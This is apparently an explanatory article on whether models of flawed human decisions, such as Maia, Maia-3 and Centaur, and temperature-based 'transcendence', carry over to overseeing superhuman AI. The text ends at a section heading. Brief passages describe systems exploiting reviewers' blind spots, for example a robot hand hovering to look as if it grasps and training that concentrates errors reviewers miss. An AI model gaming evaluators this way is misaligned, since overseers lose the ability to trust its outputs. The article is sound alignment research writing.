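# Whether methods for modelling flawed human decisions transfer to aligning superhuman AI

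## The question and the ideas it rests on

A human model is a mathematical or learned description of how people decide, including how they err. Such models are useful in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Alignment methods mostly learn from what people do or approve of, and people make mistakes. A system that assumes every choice reflects what the person wants will learn the mistakes too. With a good model of how people err, it could in principle correct for those mistakes.

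Researchers developed most methods for modelling flawed human decisions with systems that were no better at the task than the people guiding them. The question is whether these methods still work when the system is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. The people supervising it cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. A human model fitted to the way reviewers misread one page of code might still hold for the million lines. It might also be useless there, and nobody could tell that from the reviewers' answers.

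In 2023 that was still in the future. By October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that human reviewers were fast becoming the weak link in oversight, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex work.

### Learning from people

Imitation learning is the most direct way to learn from people. The training data are records of situations and what somebody did in each, such as a chess position and the move played. Training adjusts the system until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the learner is not in general meant to outperform the expert it copies. Copying makes sense when the expert is better than the learner, and McIlroy-Young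 and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that most of the literature has had this case in mind. They instead built Maia, a chess model that predicts the moves of players far weaker than the best engines.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs instead of demonstrating the task themselves. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system can become better at the task than the people judging it, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. According to Burns and colleagues, RLHF works very well as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. But imitation and feedback both assume high-quality supervision, so it is unclear whether either will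 work for superhuman systems.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might point out flaws to the person rating an answer, or two AI systems might debate the answer in front of a human judge.

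### What "superhuman" means, and how chess measures it

Superhuman here means better than the best humans at a stated task, by a stated measure. Checking whether a system is superhuman requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the supervisor under study. AISI's agenda assumes that every output has a quality somebody could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it at the time. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow a program's code can still run it to see whether it works. It is much less obvious what the correct answer would be for a plan to redesign a city.

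Chess is convenient for studying human mistakes because it offers a record of them at every skill level and machines strong enough to identify them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date definitive superhuman play by machines to 2005 at the latest, and people have kept playing online in enormous numbers. Game results are ground truth about who is stronger. For a single move, the closest equivalent is usually a strong engine's evaluation, which is very good but still an estimate.

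The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, a number that goes up or down after each game. For players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, the figure in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess. Over a hundred games that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses at all. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, as *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) puts it, or an expected score of about 0.91. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula. Adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction, so a rating means something only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and 1900 on one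 website need not equal 1900 on another.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

How much a model of human decisions must account for depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Averaging many judgements reduces random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next, but does not remove systematic errors, which people make repeatedly in the same direction.

If a judge has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and each judgement is independent of the others, then the majority of 101 judgements on one question will be right about 98% of the time. The expected number of correct judgements is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, and the majority is right whenever at least 51 are correct. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, and equally so, the majority of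 a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

Suppose instead that the judge is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40%. This judge also scores 60% on a single pass through the questions. But it gives the same answer all 101 times it judges a question, so the majority vote still scores 60%.

Real judges fall in between, and averaging their judgements can reduce accuracy. Someone who is always right on half the questions and right only 20% of the time on the other half also scores 60% overall. A majority vote over 101 such independent judgements is still always right on the first half but almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy drops to 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the accuracy of very large groups approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the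 share in which they favour neither answer.

Asking 101 different people may not help either. Even if they have never met, they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "common causes", and they lead people to make the same errors.

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists framing effects (the wording of a choice changes the choice), loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain) and anchoring (an earlier number pulls an estimate towards itself). It objects that models treating people as rational apart from some noise leave out all of these errors. Adding the known biases to a model helps only as far as the list is complete. Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* that anyone designing supervision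 can overcome noise by taking more samples, but has to ask people different questions where they are systematically wrong.

### What a human model is for

Researchers put human models to work in at least five ways, and "does it transfer?" is a different question for each.

The simplest use of these methods is to copy a person's decisions. Success then means matching what people do, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg distinguish from the more usual aim of performing well against ground truth. Copying transfers if a system built on superhuman machinery can still predict what a much weaker person will do, including their blunders, and keep doing so in situations that arise only because a strong system is present. Such success does not by itself make anything superhuman. Paul Christiano observes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads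 to mimicry "and no farther".

A human model can also be used to keep a system that is meant to outperform people close to human behaviour. Training rewards the system for results and penalises actions to which the human model gives low probability. The hope is that the system will become stronger than people without behaving strangely. For this method to transfer, staying close to human behaviour must still provide the intended benefit, such as safety or a partner whom people can follow, at a level of skill where doing better often means doing something people would not do. The penalty alone cannot distinguish helpful departures from human behaviour from harmful ones.

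Reward inference uses a model of human decision-making to infer what a person wants from what they do. Suppose a chess player leaves a queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. The player may have wanted to lose the queen or may have overlooked the threat, and the move alone does not show which. The system decides between these explanations using its model of human mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" because it determines which parts of human behaviour the system should keep and which it should throw out. Inference transfers if the goal it recovers is still what the person wants when a far stronger system pursues it by means the person never considered.

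Another option is to correct the person's labels or ratings before training on them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believed the system was doing. For example, an evaluator might approve of a robot hand that seems to have grasped an object but is only hovering between it and the camera. Taking the approval literally would reward hovering, but accounting for the evaluator's belief would reward grasping instead. Such a correction transfers if it is still right on work that nobody can check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is pessimistic about this, arguing that people's systematic errors about superhuman systems are very difficult to model.

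Designing supervision that tolerates human mistakes may require less knowledge of the person than modelling those mistakes does. Irving considers assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without knowing which ones, and looks for rules of debate under which a claim wins only if the argument for it survives that many errors. This requires only the bound on errors, not a detailed theory of human bias. Transfer then means that the bound still holds for the questions a stronger system puts to the judge, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

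### What transfer has to cross

The phrase "better than its supervisor" conflates several differences between the setting where researchers fit a model of human decisions and the setting where they want to rely on it.

One is the step from easy questions to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) starts from the observation that people label easy questions cheaply and mostly correctly, while labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors. Easy-to-hard generalisation means performance on the hard questions after training only on the easy ones. It involves no superhuman system. For example, a model might be trained on school problems and then tested on a university exam, which a professor can mark. For a model of human decisions, the worry is that people's mistakes change in kind as the questions get harder. People may mostly get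 easy questions wrong through inattention but get hard ones wrong because they lack the idea they need, so a description of the first kind of mistake would be a poor guide to the second.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) states that people cannot reliably supervise superhuman models on the hardest tasks. Researchers therefore study substitutes for that situation, such as training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues, who proposed this setup, warn that weak models may make different errors from the ones people will make. They also note that their strong models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model because there are no examples of superhuman work to train on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can currently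 test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Chess partly avoids this problem because its rules determine who won.

The remaining gap is between passive data and a system optimised against the human's judgement. When people played the games in a chess database, nobody was searching for moves that would make a later model of human play fail, whereas training on approval in effect searches for whatever the reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, always the same ones. That is an excellent record on a random sample, but a system that tries 500 random bad answers has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one the reviewer will pass, and training then reinforces it.

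Irving describes the same problem as a difference between two distributions of questions, the ones people normally meet and the ones trained debaters end up asking them. The debaters' questions could all fall within the small fraction of normal questions that people get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect that optimising a system for human approval will concentrate its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI errors may not resemble human errors, so reviewers' practice at catching colleagues' mistakes may be of limited use.

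Either of these gaps can exist without the other. A chess engine that learned by playing itself is far beyond human level, but its training never rewarded it for impressing anyone. A human model that works alongside such an engine has transferred from human-level to superhuman AI without any pressure on its weak points. A mediocre chatbot trained on its users' ratings has less knowledge than those users but puts a lot of pressure on their judgement.

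## Predicting human decisions, mistakes included

Of the five uses of a human model, copying human decisions is the easiest to test, because any recorded decision kept out of training can be used as a test. In chess, the share of human moves that the best models predict rose from about 52% in 2020 to 57% in 2026. Many of the moves they still miss are probably unpredictable, which would make this progress less slow than it sounds.

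### How Maia works

Maia reuses the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores promising continuations, and AlphaZero picks its move from the results.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept the network but replaced its self-play training data with games between people on Lichess, a free chess website. The network learned to predict the move the person had made, good or bad. They sorted the games into nine rating bands of 100 points each, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band.

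They also removed the search, so Maia's prediction is the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Although people look ahead when they play, adding even a very small search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because it rejects tempting moves whose drawbacks the players had missed. Giving the network the previous six moves by each side as input raised accuracy by about 3 points.

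Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model predicts the move the human played. The test excluded each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. Even in the worst mismatch, the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 46% of the moves made by 1100-rated players.

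### Why weakened engines predict people badly

Chess websites had long offered beatable computer opponents by limiting how many moves ahead a strong engine looks. Maia would be unnecessary if this made engines err as people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen versions of Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, each with a different limit. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves.

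Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the most accurate for nearly every group of players, although it played far better than the people whose moves it was predicting. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, predicted moves somewhat more accurately. Its weaker versions were copies from earlier in its training, and the most accurate version reached 46%. But one mid-strength version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so its predictions were not specific to any of those skill levels.

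An engine limited to three moves searches everything within that range and nothing beyond it. A person may overlook a bishop on the far side of the board but correctly follow a forced sequence for many more than three moves. The two can lose equally often while making quite different mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gains and loses strength "largely orthogonally" to the way people do. Matching a person's results is therefore poor evidence that a model captures their errors.

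Maia also predicted human moves more accurately than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including large mistakes. All the models were less accurate on bad moves than on good ones.

### Predicting the mistake itself

Knowing that a player is about to make a mistake can be more useful than knowing exactly which move they will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They used the results of human games to convert Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning. The training set contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves.

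The network predicted blunders with 67.7% accuracy from the board alone, on a test set with equal numbers of blunders and non-blunders, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy rose to 71.7% when it also received information available to a spectator, such as the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's evaluation of the position. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 63.0% with the same information. Using Maia's move predictions to spot blunders worked far less well than using the dedicated network.

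Testing on an even split of blunders and other moves makes the network look more reliable as a warning system than it would be in real games. If one move in twenty were a blunder and the network were right 71.7% of the time on both kinds of move, only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. Such warnings could still help someone decide which moves to check again, but they would be a poor basis for overruling a player.

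A second version of the task used positions that had come up more than ten times, mostly in openings and endgames. The network had to predict whether more than a tenth of the players who faced a position had blundered in it, and the best version was right 76.9% of the time. So some positions are recognisably likely to mislead people in general. Asking more people does not remove shared errors like these, although a tenth of players is well short of the majority needed to swing a vote.

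### From rating bands to single players

Nine separately trained networks can give an implausible picture of how people improve. They might predict that players in one rating band find the right move, players in the next band up blunder, and players in the band above that find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with a single network. It learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of eleven rating bands. The embeddings for the player and the opponent change which features of the position the network emphasises.

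Maia-2 predicted human chess moves with an average accuracy of 53.3% across three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best of the old networks. Consistency across ratings improved more. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the old networks. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, whereas changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. Since the same network predicts moves for beginners and experts, it may still represent the right move when it predicts a beginner's blunder.

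Two players with the same rating can have quite different habits. Earlier work had adapted Maia to individuals, but this took about 5,000 games per person, and 99% of Lichess players have played fewer. With 1,000 games, the adapted model was worse than the original. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number needed to 20 with a method called Maia4All.

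Maia4All first trains Maia-2 further on "prototype" players, who have long game records and are drawn evenly from all the rating bands, and gives each one an embedding. For a new player, a second network compares their games with those of the prototypes. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest matches, and further training adjusts it while keeping the rest of the model fixed. With 20 games, accuracy on players new to the model rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20.

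These gains complicate the distinction between random and systematic error. A choice that looks random when only the player's rating is known may be a habit of that player, so part of what a population model treats as noise is systematic error.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether models of individual chess players remain accurate when those players face each other. He trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, leaving out the games they had played against each other, and then had the models play one another. With one of his two methods, the simulated openings resembled the real ones most closely under the correct assignment of models to players, out of 40,320 possible assignments, though the resemblance was only partial. The method also used Stockfish to discourage poor moves, so the result is better evidence about opening preferences than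 about mistakes.

### A common test

Accuracy figures are comparable only if the models are tested on the same positions. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compiled the test set that later work has used, which contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Each player in a blitz game usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Like the original Maia test, the set leaves out opening moves and moves made in severe time trouble. The paper's model, Allie, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign.

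Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with its predecessors on this set.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
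| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how they relate in a given position, for example along a bishop's diagonal. Its input includes both players' ratings, the current position and the previous seven. A version with only 5 million parameters reached 55.4% accuracy. The same architecture, trained on engine games instead of human ones, made the chess engine Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. So an architecture good enough for a superhuman engine is also good at predicting club players' moves, provided it is trained on club players' games.

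Some of the differences in the table have little to do with how well each model captures human thinking. Maia-2 is at a disadvantage in this test because it learned from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and a Lichess rating of 1800 in rapid indicates a weaker player than 1800 in blitz. It also receives only the current position. When Monroe and colleagues removed earlier positions from the input to their 5-million-parameter model, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.0%, with the largest drop for low-rated players. Recent moves probably carry information about the player beyond their rating.

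The time left on the clock also helps predict a player's move. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, added the last 20 moves and the time remaining to a small model of rapid games and reached 55.23% accuracy, on a different set of positions. He attributes 5.2 percentage points of that to move history and 2.4 to time. The history figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because his model scored only about 47.6% without the additions, and a weaker model has more to gain from new information. Maia-2 scores well above that from the position alone. The improvement from the clock, however, held in every rating band, and it makes sense that people choose differently when they are about to run out of time.

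### Why the ceiling is far below 100%

Suppose that in some position half of all players with a given rating choose one move, 30% choose another and 20% a third. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has nothing left to learn, but its top prediction will be right only half the time. In general, the highest move-matching accuracy any model can reach is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \, p(a \mid x)\right]$$

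where $x$ is everything the model receives about the situation, $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the person plays move $a$, and the average runs over the test positions. The ceiling depends on $x$. Adding the clock, the previous moves or the player's identity can raise it, but some variation would remain even then, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player does not always make the same choice in the same position.

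Nobody can measure this ceiling directly for most positions, since they occur only once. Monroe and colleagues infer it from how much predictions improve as models get larger. Increasing the size of Maia-3 improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones, and accuracy seemed to level off near 50% at low and middle ratings. They argue that weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, while strong play is more consistent but takes a more capable model to predict. This is plausible, though a plateau could also mean that larger models of the same kind lack the same information as smaller ones.

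Move-matching accuracy also penalises a model for varying its moves as people do. In the example above, a model that always played the most likely move would match the human 50% of the time. A model that picked its moves at random with the correct probabilities would match only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), even though it would imitate a population better.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, proposed comparing the overall distribution of moves instead. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov, and it matched 45.5% of the players' moves. Adding a search lowered this to 26.3% but brought the distribution of moves closer to that of the real players. They warn that the search may simply have smoothed the distribution. That seems a serious worry, because their method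 reduces every move to a cell on a 15-by-15 grid, so a model can match the share of moves in each cell while playing the wrong moves.

Engine analysis becomes more useful for predicting human moves as players get stronger. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) improved Maia-3's predictions of players rated above 3000 on Lichess by giving a second, small network Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves and training it to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy in blitz games rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest where the move Maia-3 ranked most likely had a tactical flaw and the human had avoided it, which suggests that these players were calculating rather than relying on pattern recognition. Zhang and colleagues found that search began to help Allie's predictions at a rating of about 2300, whereas it had hurt Maia's predictions of players rated 1100 to 1900.

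Carlson also had to make sure the players were human. Engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000. Removing them left 105 players in the test for that range. Without this check, he would have fitted the model largely to machine play, and its high accuracy would have wrongly suggested that it predicted humans well.

### Beyond chess

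*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' predictions with a large record of choices people had made between gambles. Models of that time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted choices that fit expected value theory more closely than people's real choices did. Under that theory, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50, and people always take the option worth more. The models made this mistake despite having learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which might be expected to teach them how people decide.

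The researchers also gave the models other people's choices and asked what those people wanted. The models' answers closely matched those of human participants, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models had apparently learned how people explain behaviour, which is different from how people behave. An assistant that assumes people choose rationally would tend to read a user's mistake as a preference. The result may not hold for the much stronger models that have since replaced those in the study.

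As with Maia, one remedy is to train on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025) collected 160 psychology experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in tasks that range from memory tests to repeated gambles. They wrote out every experiment as text, including the instructions and each participant's successive answers. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the answers. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

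In the first test, Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for individual tasks. If these are natural logarithms, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

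The researchers then moved further from the training data:

| Change from the training data | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story: a familiar task about spaceships, retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure: a choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain: logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

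The first two results are good evidence that Centaur's predictions hold up under moderate changes. The third is weaker than it looks, because a score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of about 19% for the answer the person gave. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, so uniform guessing would give 20% if the experiment kept that format. Fine-tuning improved on Llama's predictions, but those were very poor to begin with.

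All these tests gave Centaur the participant's earlier answers, which makes prediction easier because people often choose similarly across similar rounds. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur through three experiments in which it saw only its own earlier answers. In one, a gambling task that involves exploring unfamiliar options, it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. In another, it reproduced both the participants' average behaviour and the variety of their strategies.

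Critics doubt that good scores mean the model uses the task the way people do. According to *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* in The Brighter Side of News, researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur probably overfitted, learning patterns in the answers without understanding what each task required. A preprint makes a similar claim in its title, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. The simulations partly answer this criticism, because they gave Centaur no human answers to continue, but they cover only three of 160 experiments.

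Other critics question whether Centaur explains human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that before calling a system human-like, researchers should compare how it and people produce their outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. Another preprint, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praises Psych-101 as a resource but disputes the claim that Centaur advances a theory of cognition.

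The lack of a mechanism might not matter to someone who only wants to predict mistakes. It matters when the model is used to predict what people will do in a situation unlike any in the data, because there is then no theory to guide the prediction. For example, critics interviewed by the journal Science (2025) said Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. Limited memory is one of the best-documented human weaknesses, and a model of human error that lacks it could badly overestimate what a person reviewing a long document will remember.

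### Predicting a choice and endorsing it

The chess results show that people's mistakes are regular enough to learn. Maia predicts even blunders better than Leela does, and the blunder network's accuracy is well above chance. But these regularities are specific to particular people and conditions. Maia's accuracy falls as players' ratings move away from the band it was trained on, and Maia-3 misses part of what elite players do. A low error rate on held-out games from the same website therefore gives little assurance that a model will predict new kinds of decisions accurately.

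Predicting a person's choices also does not show which ones the person would stand by. Maia is trained to reproduce brilliant sacrifices and careless losses of a piece alike. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg needed Stockfish, which judges positions far better than the players do, to identify the mistakes. They also had to assume that the players wanted to win, since a bad move alone does not show whether it was deliberate.

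In rated chess, it is nearly always safe to assume that players want to win. When a person asks an AI system for help with something else, the system may have to work out the person's goal, and there may be no stronger judge to label the errors. More records of the same kind would improve predictions of what people do, but would not settle what they want or which decisions were mistakes. Most players would take back a move that left a rook undefended, and many would stand by a risky attack that failed, but the Lichess database records both only as moves played.

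## When a copy of flawed players outplays them

A system that only copies people can become better than they are, at least in chess. A model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below reached a rating of about 1500. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics survey, calls human demonstrations "an upper bound that the policy cannot exceed", but the chess model exceeded it by leaving out mistakes that the players did not have in common. This also limits how far the method can go, because the model would still copy the mistakes they did have in common.

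### The argument for a cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that the cap holds under certain conditions. Suppose the training data come from $k$ players, each equally likely to have made the recorded move in any position. A model that learns perfectly will then have a policy equal to the average of theirs:

$$\hat{f}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid x)$$

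Here $f_i(a \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses move $a$ in position $x$. Picking moves at random with the averaged probabilities amounts to picking one of the players at random and making that player's move. If $R$ is the average quality of a policy's moves, then

$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

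The proof doesn't apply if the model does something other than sample from the probabilities it learned, or if people supply more of the examples on the subjects they understand best.

### Playing the most common move

Programs that sample from a model usually have a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the model almost always plays the most likely one.

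Suppose three players face the same position, and each finds the best move half the time. The rest of the time, one takes a pawn, another gives a pointless check and the third retreats a bishop. The best move therefore makes up 50% of the pooled data, and each mistake about 17%. At a temperature of 1, the copy plays the best move half the time, as the players do. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the best move.

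Now suppose all three grab the pawn when they miss the best move. The best move and the mistake are then tied at 50%, so lowering the temperature changes nothing. If the players find the best move only 40% of the time, a low temperature makes the copy grab the pawn every time, so it plays worse than any of them.

| How often each player finds the best move | Mistakes | Copy at τ = 1 | Copy at τ = 0.5 | Copy near τ = 0 |
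|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Three different moves | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 40% | Three different moves | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| 50% | The same move | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | The same move | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The best move needs only a larger share of the players' choices than any single mistake, even if that share is less than half. Each player's mistakes also need not be random. The pawn-grabber makes the same mistake every time, but pooling removes it because the other two players have different bad habits.

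### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a 2024 model called ChessFormer, which is unrelated to the Chessformer architecture that Monroe and colleagues introduced with Maia-3 in 2026. Their model has 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written records of games. It never received the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three versions on 2023 Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each version then played 300 games against Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

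At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 versions both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage of the paper puts the 1000 version at about 1450. Even at 1450, it could expect to score about 93% against a player rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, none of the models exceeded its limit, as the proof predicts. The researchers estimated Stockfish's rating from its games against the Maia models, so these ratings are approximate, but an error of several hundred points seems unlikely.

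To find out where the extra strength came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 version had played at near-zero temperature and compared its move at every turn with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with large gains in a few positions and little change in most. This fits the majority-vote explanation, because a few blunders decide many games between weak players, and different players blunder in different ways. The copy was still far from strong, choosing Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

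The 1500 version did not exceed its rating limit even at low temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its training data were not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. This is some evidence for the explanation, but such positions are mostly openings and endgames, and varied moves are not necessarily varied mistakes. A model of this size may also be unable to play much above 1500 without seeing the board, since two versions with different training data both ended up at about that level. Training a larger model on the same games would help to distinguish between these explanations.

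### Which errors cancel

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give an exact condition for errors to be scattered enough. They imagine an ideal expert who has one right action in every situation. The learner sees only a noisy version of this expert, which errs with probability at most $\alpha$. No single action accounts for more than a fraction $\rho$ of the errors. The right action then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and any wrong one at most $\alpha\rho$, so the right action is the most common one whenever

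$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$$

Their method for learning from an expert whose noise is unknown needs this condition. The three players with different mistakes satisfy it, because $0.5 \times (1 + 1/3)$ is about 0.67. If the players all share one mistake, $\rho$ is 1 and the left side is exactly 1. Without some assumption of this kind, even unlimited data may not reveal what the ideal expert would do, since a population that usually makes one particular mistake looks the same as one that usually plays that move because it is right.

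Sriraman and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed to recover the ideal expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, even when the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. If an expert errs at 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no error. After an error, the rest of the recording may cover situations the ideal expert would never have reached.

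Asking the noisy expert what to do in situations the learner reaches avoids the exponential growth. In one experiment, models had to add 31 numbers step by step, learning from an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and could not recover. Models that copied the expert's recordings learned nothing, while those trained with a version of the questioning method reached perfect accuracy. An early blunder does less damage in chess, because the game still contains plenty of ordinary positions. The questioning method would be harder to use with a superhuman learner, because people would have to answer questions about situations that only the stronger system reaches, and their mistakes there would still have to be scattered.

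How scattered real mistakes are varies a great deal. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI models in a mathematics competition, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes $N$ correlated votes are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At $r = 0.3$, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even a million are worth only about 3.3.

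*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case of shared mistakes among 15 language models. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 responses from an AI model to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. When the majority was wrong, often none of the 16 responses was correct. These voters were AI models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people share mistakes, but they show how quickly voting stops helping when voters share them.

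### When the people who know write more

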